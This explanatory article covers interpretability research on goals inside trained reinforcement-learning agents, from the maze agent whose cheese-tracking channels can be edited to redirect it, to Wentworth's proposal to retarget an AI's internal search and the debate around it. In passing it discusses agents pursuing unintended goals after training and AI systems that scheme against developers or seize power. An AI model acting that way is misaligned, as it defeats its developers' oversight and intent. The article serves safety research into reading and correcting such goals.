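# Finding and changing goal representations inside trained reinforcement-learning agents

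## Trained agents, learned goals and the tools for looking inside

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The agent takes in an observation, such as a game screen, picks an action, and occasionally receives a number called a reward. Over millions of steps, a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it receives more reward. In most current systems, the agent chooses actions using a neural network called the policy, which takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

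Nobody writes a goal into a trained agent's network, but trained agents often move as though they were heading for something. Researchers have looked inside them for the activity that encodes the target. This activity counts as a goal representation if the agent's later actions depend on it. Retargeting means editing the agent's internals so that it pursues something else, while leaving its observation unchanged. The practical interest is safety, because an agent can do well in every test its developers run and still pursue something they did not intend once conditions change. Developers who could read the goal directly, or overwrite it, could find or fix the problem before then.

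### How reward shapes a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the method used to train the best-studied of these agents. The agent plays for a while under its current policy, and a second output, the critic, predicts future reward. For each action, the algorithm estimates an "advantage", which is how much better things went than the critic predicted. It then changes the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To limit each round of changes, the algorithm is set up so that once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further brings no gain.

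Reward affects this loop only by setting the direction and size of weight changes. The policy need not receive it as an input, and no part of the network is designed to store a goal. Turner (2022) concluded from this, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and the agent ends up with whatever computations produce those actions. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red thing in the environment, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. The reward does not determine which of the two the network learns.

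One participant in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* rejects this conclusion even for methods like PPO, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself runs a learning algorithm. The objection probably matters little for a small network without memory, which cannot carry what it learns from one step to the next, but it may matter more for large agents.

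A satnav stores its destination in a variable separate from its map and search procedure, so the destination can be changed without altering either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses agents with a similar division, in which one model predicts the results of actions and another scores them. If the scoring model is wrong, better predictions can make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. A PPO policy is not designed with such a division, but training may produce something like it. The researcher John Wentworth's proposal to redirect an agent's internal search is based on the hope that it does. Training may instead produce a large collection of reactions to particular sights, with no variable that stores a goal.

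### The maze agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) set out to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One of their tests used a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a randomly generated maze. They changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, then tested the agent with the cheese placed at random, as in the original game. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

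They also varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for cheese until the region was quite large. Later researchers have mostly studied the internals of the agent trained with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. In unfamiliar mazes, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, and in a few it reaches neither.

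*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it takes in a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and either moves up, down, left or right or does nothing. Reaching the cheese ended the episode with a reward of +10. Training covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps, which took Langosco and colleagues roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image.

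The mouse's behaviour is a case of goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit, in new situations, of something other than what training was meant to reward. Competence is the important word. A mouse that bumped into walls in unfamiliar mazes would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a formula by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$. On the first, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$; on the second, it comes from a "device" $d$, a fixed table of responses to what is in front of it:

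$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight on each candidate. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low in the new environment but, on average, the agent explanation makes the paths more probable than the device explanation does. In a small grid world, the formula classified simulated walkers correctly. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a walker that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and moved at random when off it. The paper acknowledges that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. Because the calculation uses only paths, it can show that a network acts as if it had a goal, but not which internal mechanisms produce that behaviour.

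Another of their experiments shows why one should look inside an agent. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training, against a wall. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The policy continued right through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and critic share most of their layers and learned from the same rewards, but the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. Neither had learned the coin as its goal. So even a network this simple may not have a single goal.

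### Layers, channels and activations

The network's first convolutional layer slides many small detectors across the screenshot of the maze. A detector for yellow, for example, measures how yellow the patch beneath it is at each position. This produces a grid of numbers that are high over the cheese and low over walls and corridors. The grid is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. Each detector produces its own channel, and the next layer slides its detectors over the whole stack of channels, so it can respond to combinations such as yellow with a wall to the left. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that define the detectors, while the network computes new activations for each screenshot.

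Real detectors are seldom this tidy, but the layout is accurate. About halfway through the maze network there are 128 channels of 16×16 positions, or 32,768 activations. Each position corresponds to a patch of the screenshot, so a person can look at a channel as a coarse map. Information travels only a short distance per layer, and only the last layers can combine the whole picture, so activity at one position halfway through mostly reflects what is near that spot in the maze. This makes the network easier to read by eye than most other architectures. Mini and colleagues could therefore look through the channels, pick out eleven that follow the cheese, and redirect the mouse by editing one of them.

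### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a given fact from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. To probe the maze agent for the cheese's position, a researcher would run the agent on thousands of mazes, record the activations at some layer, and label each record with the true position. The researcher would then fit a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, and test it on new mazes. High accuracy means the position is present at that layer in a form the classifier can extract.

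A probe can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the feature being probed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the known problems with probes, including that a powerful one can memorise its training examples. The usual check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Another is to probe a network with random weights, since a probe can read a good deal of information even from random features. Both checks matter for mazes because the cheese is visible in the input image, so a decent probe might well find it in a network that had learned nothing.

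Even when a probe passes every such check, the network may never use the fact that the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this in an image network trained to count black shapes, which it did without error. The network cuts a picture into patches, keeps separate activations for each patch, and gives its answer from an additional summary position. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, a probe could read little from the same patches, but replacing their activations flipped the answer. From the middle layers on, a probe could read the count at the summary position, but that position affected the answer only in the last layers.

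This evidence comes from one network and a set of artificial pictures, but the probe was misleading in both directions, and the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a related gap in a fact-checking task with truthful and deceptive answers, where the features most useful to a probe can differ substantially from the features that drive behaviour. A goal representation has to be causally used, meaning that the network's output depends on it, and not just decodable, meaning that an outside observer can extract it.

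To partly test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether behaviour suffers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that damage suggests the network used the information, provided the deletion removed nothing else, but that an absence of damage shows little, because the network may hold a second copy. They advise treating probes as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test.

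### Changing activations

Resampling, also called activation patching, replaces some activations with those the same network computed on another input. For the maze agent the procedure goes like this. Run the network on maze B and store the values of the chosen channels. Run it on maze A, stop at the same layer, overwrite those channels with the stored values, and let the computation finish. If $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of stepping towards the cheese, the effect is

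$$M(\text{normal run on A}) - M(\text{run on A with values from B})$$

Choosing different mazes as maze B tests whether the channels carry only the position of the cheese. If they do, values from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should make no difference, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change the mouse's course.

Resampling thus provides evidence of use, which a probe cannot, but it can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists several problems: the transplanted values may be incompatible with the rest of the run, a redundant circuit may mask the effect, or the behaviour may depend on activity spread more widely than the part replaced. It can also be unclear what information the transplanted values carry. Huang and Chang replaced a square's middle-layer activations in a one-shape picture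 with those from the same square in a two-shape picture. The square was unchanged, but the network now answered "two", so the activations over the square also carried information about the rest of the picture.

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a layer's activations to change behaviour. The most common method of making one is to subtract the activations of one run from those of another, or the average of many runs from the average of many others. Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) explain this with a two-activation network in the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which preceded the paper of the same name. If a maze with cheese gives activations of (1, 3) and the same maze without cheese gives (0, 2), the "cheese vector" is (1, 1). Subtracting it in a later run would turn activations of (4, 5) into (3, 4). Researchers often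 multiply the vector by a coefficient first to strengthen or weaken its effect.

Steering shifts the existing values by the same amount whatever the input, whereas resampling discards them. In the maze work, the vector is computed with the mouse at its starting square and then applied at every later step. If behaviour changes consistently in the expected direction, that is evidence of causal influence, but it does not explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that one vector can alter several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour by a pathway the network does not normally use, and that a vector found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

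The crudest tool is the direct edit, in which a researcher overwrites an activation with a chosen number. It needs no second input, and it can be very precise in a network whose channels work like maps. For example, a researcher can put a large number at the position corresponding to the middle of the maze and see whether the mouse goes there. If it does, the later layers respond to that number at that place. But the number may be an off-distribution activation, a value outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. In that case, the experiment shows how the later layers handle an abnormal signal, and they may handle a normal one differently. The size of the edit also needs tuning, which Mini and colleagues did by hand on a single maze.

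### What would count as a new goal

Suppose an edit works, and the mouse walks to an empty spot in the middle of the maze. Its first several steps would look the same under four different explanations. The mouse may now be seeking that spot, or it may still be seeking cheese but have a false belief about where the cheese is. The edit may have changed only the route, so that the mouse passes through the middle on its way to the usual corner, or it may have triggered a reflex to move left regardless of destination.

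The maze researchers met this problem as soon as they published. Their post described the channels that track the cheese as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why these channels weren't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese was, since that belief is what should change when somebody moves the cheese. Someone replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would already count as retargeting the motivation, because any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motivations.

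The reply is right about the parts, but changing an agent's goal still differs in practice from changing its beliefs. If someone moves the sign for a station, travellers will follow it, but they still want to reach the station and will notice the mistake when they arrive and see no trains. When an edit changes where an agent goes, a developer who wants to correct the agent's goal needs to know whether the edit changed that goal or only a belief, because the agent may drop a false belief the next time it observes the world clearly.

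## The proposal to redirect an agent's internal search

In August 2022, seven months before the maze researchers published their first results, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a way to correct an agent's goal directly. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth complained that proposals for solving it tended to be complicated schemes, which their inventors said would work better with good interpretability tools (tools for understanding a network's internals). He argued that with such tools, developers could skip the schemes, find the part of the system that works out how to reach a target, and give it a different target.

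### What the system must contain

Developers first look through the system's internal concepts for one that matches what they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". They then locate the process that searches for plans and make the concept its target, either by rewiring the network or by setting the state that the search takes as input. The target has to be expressed in the internal representation that the system learned during training.

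This only works if the system has a suitable concept. Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis that many kinds of minds end up with roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same world. He thinks developers would probably have to compose the ideal target from concepts the system already has, rather than find it ready-made, and would need experiments to learn which targets can be expressed that way. He guesses that "user intention" is a better prospect than "human values".

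The system must also contain a general-purpose search process, which Wentworth defines as any process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on that goal. This definition comes from *What's General-Purpose Search*, a follow-up published within a week because readers had understood "search" in very different ways. Many had pictured a program that generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones, which is usually very slow. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't list possible trips. They notice that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they choose a time first and then a nearby shop. They might also move the trip to the end of the day because frozen food has to go straight home.

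Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to produce such a process. The first is that training tends to find compact solutions, because a solution that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more of the possible networks implement it. If the training tasks are varied enough, one general planner needs fewer parameters than many specialized ones. The second reason is that planners break problems into subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner first looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. A planner that calls itself on subproblems has to keep accepting new targets, so it would already need the slot that a developer wants to write to.

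### What it would solve

Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which means choosing the right target, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to adopt it. The mouse that learned to go to the corner shows a failure of inner alignment. Wentworth holds that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem because developers would overwrite whatever target training produced. He says many other schemes only move the problem elsewhere.

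Developers would still have to choose a target, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. They would want a target that fails gracefully, and would need it to survive changes in the system's concepts as it learns more. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed, to avoid producing a misaligned system before they had retargeted it.

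Wentworth sees two consolations if either assumption is false. Many rival schemes would also have problems, and a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second applies only if dangerous intelligence depends on this kind of search, which is far from settled.

### Whether capable systems search at all

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, commented on the post that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but the systems that matter probably won't run a retargetable search. He considers the idea that they will a very specific claim about how intelligence works, when little is known about the subject. He also argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the rules of thumb that point towards good options. A network limited to $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence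 lies in whatever proposed those plans, and changing how the system chooses among them may not change much.

Wentworth answered that efficient search doesn't work by brute force, and gave the example of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* keeps a list of places it could explore next and picks the place $n$ with the lowest score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to reach $n$ and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the distance left. Shah pointed out that this makes things worse for retargeting, because the goal enters twice. A developer would have to change both the destination and the heuristic, and good heuristics tend to be highly specific to their goal.

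Wentworth's reply was that general methods exist for producing heuristics. One is relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path to the target $t$ would be a straight line, so the straight-line distance is a usable heuristic for the real maze:

$$h(n) = \lVert n - t \rVert$$

With this heuristic, changing $t$ updates both parts of the algorithm. Wentworth thinks most heuristics are like this, specific to an environment but useful for many goals within it. If the network had instead memorised each square's distance from one exit, the heuristic would still give distances to that exit after the destination changed. Which kind of heuristic a network learns is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how much the goal varied in training.

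Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search for a single fixed goal. He saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the search is a subroutine, and another part of the system sets what it searches for. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind, but with much of the subgoal-setting happening inside the search. He proposed changing only the outermost call, which sets the overall goal, so that the search could still call itself on subproblems. Shah accepted that a network could learn this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role.

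In 2022, neither of them had a trained network to cite as evidence. Researchers have since found evidence of learned planning in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The argument continues for language models. In the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one participant says that evolution produced the brain's very general learning algorithm, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, tends to produce shallower and more task-specific circuits. Wentworth's argument from compactness predicts the opposite.

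OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, also revived the dispute. One forum participant thought their success made Shah's argument about inefficiency look ironic. Shah responded that getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could overwrite. He agreed that people can easily redirect such a model by rewriting its prompt. But a prompt is part of what the model observes, so rewriting it is not retargeting in the sense used here. It also helps only if the model reliably follows its prompt, and Shah said that if this stayed true up to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem.

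### What a new target would cost

A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* illustrated the objection about heuristics with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish combines search, which can be retargeted, with specialised aids that only help it win. Someone who wanted it to hoard pawns instead could keep the search but would have to discard the rules for judging whether a move is likely to win, and probably recompute the table of solved endgames. Finding equally good aids for the new goal might require a separate learning process. So even a system that contained the concept of human values might be bad at predicting which actions serve those values, and would lose out to systems with more specialised skills.

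Other commenters replied that the AI systems people worry about most generalise well, so they can't be that specialised. One of them expected retargeted systems to pursue human values inefficiently "but well enough to save the day". The original critic thought that even moderate competition would make the inefficiency matter. Both sides expect some loss of competence, but they disagree about how large it would be and whether it would be fatal. An experimenter could measure the loss, at least in small agents.

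### Retargeting an adult human

Shah also asked Wentworth whether he could retarget an adult human if he fully understood the brain and could edit it. Shah expected that he couldn't. Wentworth answered "basically" yes, although the result would be quite unlike a normal person. He described a man whose job over two years had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth argued that people must have a retargetable search process somewhere, since they can take on such varied tasks. He added that most people spend most of their time not really using it.

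The argument resumed at the end of 2025 in the comments on Wentworth's annual statement of his plans, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). A critic there granted that, after perhaps a century of neuroscience and philosophy, someone might be able to edit a person to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, since people already take up such problems on a whim. But the critic argued that over longer periods the person's habits, principles and drives would again guide their behavior, because human values are spread across the mind, with no single slot for an ultimate goal. The critic said it was a mistake to infer such a slot from the ability to take on short tasks.

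Another commenter defended the idea by pointing out that people can imagine having quite different goals and make plans for them that aren't much worse than their real plans. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely independent of the goal, at least over short periods. An edit that could start that kind of thinking and keep it going permanently would already redirect a great deal of planning ability.

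The critic replied by imagining a clever person who is alone on an island for 50 years and whose mind is edited at the start to work on one hard problem in number theory. To make progress, this person must be free to ask which questions are worth pursuing, which special cases to try and when to give up on an approach. With the same freedom, they will sooner or later ask why they are working on this problem at all. Removing the ability to ask that question would probably damage the thinking that the problem requires. After looking for a way around this for a few hours, the critic was somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided that losing about nine-tenths of the person's full effort was acceptable.

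Nobody has made such an edit, but the thought experiment is a useful warning about real edits. An agent that heads for a new target for a few dozen steps may be like the person who works on a problem for ten minutes.

### Setting values in a world model

The researcher Steven Byrnes noted that retargeting doesn't require a search process that emerged by accident. Developers might build one in. Byrnes studies model-based agents, in which a value function scores what a separate world model predicts. He thinks that the human brain works in a broadly similar way. In a simple version of his picture, a thought combines several concepts, and its value is a weighted average of the values attached to them:

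$$V(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value attached to concept $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight in the thought. If someone comes to adore the moon, the value of "moon" goes up, and so does the value of every thought that includes it, from collecting moon-themed cards to training as an astronaut. In 2023, Byrnes proposed doing this deliberately to an AI system. Developers would find the activity that corresponds to a concept such as "human flourishing" and set its value very high, perhaps setting the value of every other concept to zero.

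In such an agent, goals are in the value function and beliefs are in the world model. Byrnes considers whether the edited agent might convince itself that humans were flourishing. He thinks it would not, because it would use its current values to judge the plan to deceive itself, much as someone who loves the moon would not accept a paper circle on the ceiling as a substitute. The maze agent cannot be redirected by editing its value estimates, because its critic produces them only for use in training. Changing the critic's output afterwards would not affect the mouse's moves.

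Byrnes lists several ways his plan could fail. If every other value is zero, the agent may neglect useful chores such as recharging its battery, unless it can work out how each chore serves human flourishing. He suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the agent learns to value useful steps again, but those steps might then compete with the goal. Developers could also easily pick the wrong concept, since activity recorded while a character in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words. A target like "I am being helpful" is harder still, because developers would have to identify when the system is being sincerely helpful, and they could not tell this from its behaviour.

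In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of the year's work, Byrnes wrote that this type of plan has severe problems that may or may not be solvable. His main worry is that the agent keeps learning after the edit. Even if the edit installs exactly the intended goal, the concept developers chose may stop matching what they meant by it as the agent meets new situations and considers new options.

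### Read access and write access

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes retargeting as one of several ways to control an AI system's motivations. He calls the ability to inspect motivations directly "read access" and the ability to set them directly "write access". Without write access, developers usually reward good behaviour and hope that good motivations result. This leaves an unavoidable gap in testing, because nobody can safely test how a system behaves when it has a real opportunity to seize power. Write access would avoid much of this uncertainty, though developers would still have to choose safe motivations.

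Carlsmith assumes that write access requires read access, because it would be strange if developers could write what they cannot read. Read access does not guarantee write access, since developers might discover that a system was scheming against them and have no idea how to stop it. He also expects write access to come in degrees, so developers might be able to set the broad character of a system's motivations but not the details. He considers both kinds of access out of reach for current networks, and says that plans to obtain them depend on breakthroughs rather than known steps. His later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* asks how far the study of behaviour can go when combined with some transparency into the system.

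This bears on another of Shah's original objections, that retargeting needs very good interpretability while other methods benefit from even a little. Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points at issue. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge. A debater that can show only that certain neurons are active can still warn the judge that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. As a partial answer, a commenter suggested that if developers could find a system's search process and read its target, they could restart training whenever the target was wrong. This would be slower and more expensive than overwriting the target, but developers would only need to be able to read it.

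### Where Wentworth stands now

Wentworth's plan has changed little. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes a moderately good outcome in which researchers understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, then search an AI system's concepts for a good target and redirect its internal search toward it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* keeps retargeting as the last step but treats this sequence as one of many possible plans. Almost all the work it reports is about concepts. Wentworth sees natural abstraction as the obstacle to most plans, including those that don't end in retargeting.

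The update's main example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules soon wipe out nearly all detailed information about their motion, leaving only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume useful for prediction. Any observer would have to use those quantities, however its mind worked. Wentworth has made progress on the mathematics of such cases, but says he doesn't yet know what the next big step will be. He understands less well how networks represent such concepts internally, which retargeting would depend on. One commenter doubts that the approach extends to the concepts people care about most, since "love" and "humour" may depend on having a human kind of mind.

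### What an experimenter should find

If Wentworth's account is right about a particular agent, its target should be stored in one slot. An experimenter who finds the slot should be able to write in many targets, including ones the agent never pursued in training, and the agent should pursue them about as competently as it pursued the old one. In the maze agent, overwriting a small set of activations should send the mouse to any reachable square by a sensible route around the walls, without it veering toward the cheese or the corner.

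The rival accounts predict different failures. If the network's heuristics are tied to its goal, the mouse should navigate well to a new target near the top right, where the cheese was in training, but get lost on the way to targets elsewhere. If the network has several separate drives, an edit should change one, and the others should still influence the mouse as before.

The maze agent is a limited test, because it has to do any planning in a single pass through 15 layers, and its training had little of the variety that Wentworth's argument relies on. His post later inspired a more direct test on another small game-playing agent. During the mouse's training, the cheese's position varied within a small region but the goal stayed the same, so training encouraged the network to represent a changing location but not a changing goal. An experimenter might therefore find a slot that holds the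 cheese's location, and be able to send the mouse almost anywhere by writing to it, even if the network has no slot for the mouse's goal.

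## How one edited activation moves the maze agent's target

Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a part of the maze they chose by overwriting a single activation in one of the eleven channels that track the cheese. They could not send it to some squares, mostly those far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

### Finding the channels that follow the cheese

The network's design doesn't show which of the 32,768 activations halfway through it matter for the cheese. The researchers had already made a steering vector that caused the mouse to mostly ignore the cheese, so they started with the channels that this vector affected. Mini and colleagues describe in their blog post how they had built one tool for editing mazes and another that redrew the activations whenever the maze changed. Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values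 elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and he saw no other change in its behaviour.

The team then inspected all 128 channels by eye for positive values that moved with the cheese. They found eleven such channels: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. The network therefore stores the cheese's location redundantly, so an experimenter who changes one channel leaves ten others that still carry the real location.

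Inspection by eye can find a channel that looks like a map with the cheese marked on it, but it would miss one that encodes the same location less visibly. There may therefore be more such channels than the eleven found this way.

### Swapping in values from other mazes

The researchers hypothesised that the eleven channels influence the mouse's moves only through the location of the cheese, and not through other information such as the layout of the walls. To test this, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes, where the cheese was either in the same place or somewhere else. The test follows an approach called causal scrubbing, which means randomising everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

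To measure this, Mini and colleagues looked at what they call the decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares, and the two routes from the mouse's starting square in the bottom-left corner usually overlap before they split. Across 200 mazes, they recorded how often resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square. The action changed in 40% of cases when the copied values came from mazes with the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

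If the hypothesis were exactly right, the 11% would be zero. The copied values came from a maze that shared only the cheese's location with the original, so any change in behaviour must come from other information in the channels. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect the mouse through other features of the maze, but do not identify those features. Nearby walls are a plausible candidate, since each activation at this depth mostly reflects what is close to its position in the picture. The measure may also exaggerate the effect, because where two actions are almost equally probable, a tiny disturbance can change which one ranks first.

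The 40% figure would be below 100% even if these channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese. In some mazes, the new location lies in the same direction from the decision square as the old one. In others, the mouse was going to the corner anyway and would ignore cheese in either place. So the figure does not mean that the channels control 40% of the mouse's cheese-seeking. The gap between 40% and 11% is more informative, because it shows that the cheese's location accounts for most of what these channels do at the decision square.

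A second measure gave a less favorable result. In 30 mazes, the researchers computed the mouse's action probabilities at every open square and averaged how much these changed after resampling. This time they also resampled eleven randomly chosen channels from the rest of the layer as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
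| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the randomly chosen channels, it made little difference where the cheese was in the other maze. This suggests that most channels in the layer do not carry the cheese's location in a form that affects behaviour. Under the hypothesis, the cheese-tracking channels should also cause almost no change when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but they caused more than the random channels did. On this measure, about 70% of the disturbance remained when the cheese was in the same place.

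These results were weaker than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the channels they had picked out have an unusually large influence on behaviour in general. As some evidence for this, they compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while resampling channel 52 changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

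The average also weights every square equally, so a change in a dead end the mouse never enters counts as much as a change at the fork that decides its destination. One reader of the blog post suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it. Until someone does that, the decision-square test is probably the better guide to where the mouse ends up.

The researchers also inspected individual mazes. Because the network has no memory, they could place the mouse on every open square and draw an arrow there showing which way it would tend to move. When the resampled values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the arrows hardly changed. Values copied from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner sent the mouse to that location in the original maze, although there was no cheese there. Values from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner usually sent it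 to the top right instead.

### Writing a target by hand

Resampling the eleven channels replaces 2,816 activations. Turner, who supervised the project, guessed that a much smaller change would be enough to redirect the mouse. If positive values in channel 55 mark the cheese's location, then moving those values elsewhere in the channel might make the mouse go there instead.

At every step, the network processes the screenshot normally as far as the chosen layer. The experimenter then overwrites one activation in channel 55 with +5.5, leaves the other 32,767 unchanged, and lets the computation finish. The mouse acts on the resulting probabilities. The edit doesn't change the screenshot, so the real cheese remains visible.

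To choose which activation to overwrite, the experimenter has to convert between two grids. The game draws its mazes on a grid of 25×25 squares and surrounds smaller mazes with walls to fill the space. The channel has only 16×16 positions, because earlier layers have shrunk the screenshot by keeping the largest value in each small patch. A point $x$ squares from the left edge of the game grid therefore corresponds to a point

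$$\frac{16}{25}\,x$$

positions from the left edge of the channel. A target 20 squares across is 12.8 positions across. Each activation covers about 1.6 squares in each direction, which means that the edit aims at a small neighbourhood instead of one exact square.

In the successful cases, the mouse ignores the cheese and walks to the target, following the corridors as it normally would. It has never received a reward for going to these targets, some of which lie well outside the top-right region.

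The size of the edit makes the result harder to interpret. Channel 55 normally reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is roughly nine times the usual value and well outside its normal range. The researchers used a high value because it worked better. A signal of ordinary strength may well be too weak to move the target, because ten other channels still mark the real cheese.

They also replaced the whole channel with an artificial grid that had one large positive value at the target and the same slightly negative value everywhere else. The mouse behaved almost exactly as it did after the single edit, but the real cheese attracted it a little less, presumably because the new grid had erased the mark at the cheese's location. So the channel's pattern of negative values, which the researchers could not interpret, probably matters little.

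Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The researchers did not yet understand in detail how the later layers use any of the channels.

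After such an edit, the mouse usually continues to move sensibly, even when one channel marks cheese on the left and another marks it on the right. Mini and colleagues point out that the network could have used the cheese to work out which part of the picture was the top-right corner, in which case conflicting channels might have left the mouse unable to navigate.

The edit does not work in every maze. The researchers posted results for the first three mazes they generated at random, and in one of them they could barely redirect the mouse even by editing all eleven channels. In the paper's appendix, they applied the single edits from their main examples to other mazes of the same size, and in some of these the most probable path did not change.

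### Scoring an edit

To go beyond examples, the researchers needed a number for how strongly the mouse tends towards a given square. Let $s_0$ be the starting square and $s_t$ the target, $t$ steps away along the direct route, and let $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the mouse takes the correct action $a_i$ at square $s_i$. The score, which Mini and colleagues call the normalized path probability, is

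$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t \mid \pi) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The score is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the route. Suppose the target is three steps away and the mouse takes the correct actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of walking straight there is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the score is the cube root of that, about 0.71. Taking the root makes near and far targets comparable. If the mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the route has three steps or thirty.

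The researchers computed this score for every open square in a maze and plotted the scores as a heatmap. For the unedited network, the heatmap shows where the mouse tends to go. Squares on the route from the bottom left to the top right score highest, and scores fall on either side. To make a heatmap for an edit, the researchers aimed the edit at each square in turn and scored the route to that square, so each square's score comes from a differently edited network.

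These tests used 100 mazes with the cheese removed to reduce random variation. This also makes it easier for an edit to redirect the agent, since there is no real cheese to compete with the artificial target. The scores therefore do not measure how well an edit overrides the sight of cheese, although individual examples show that it sometimes can.

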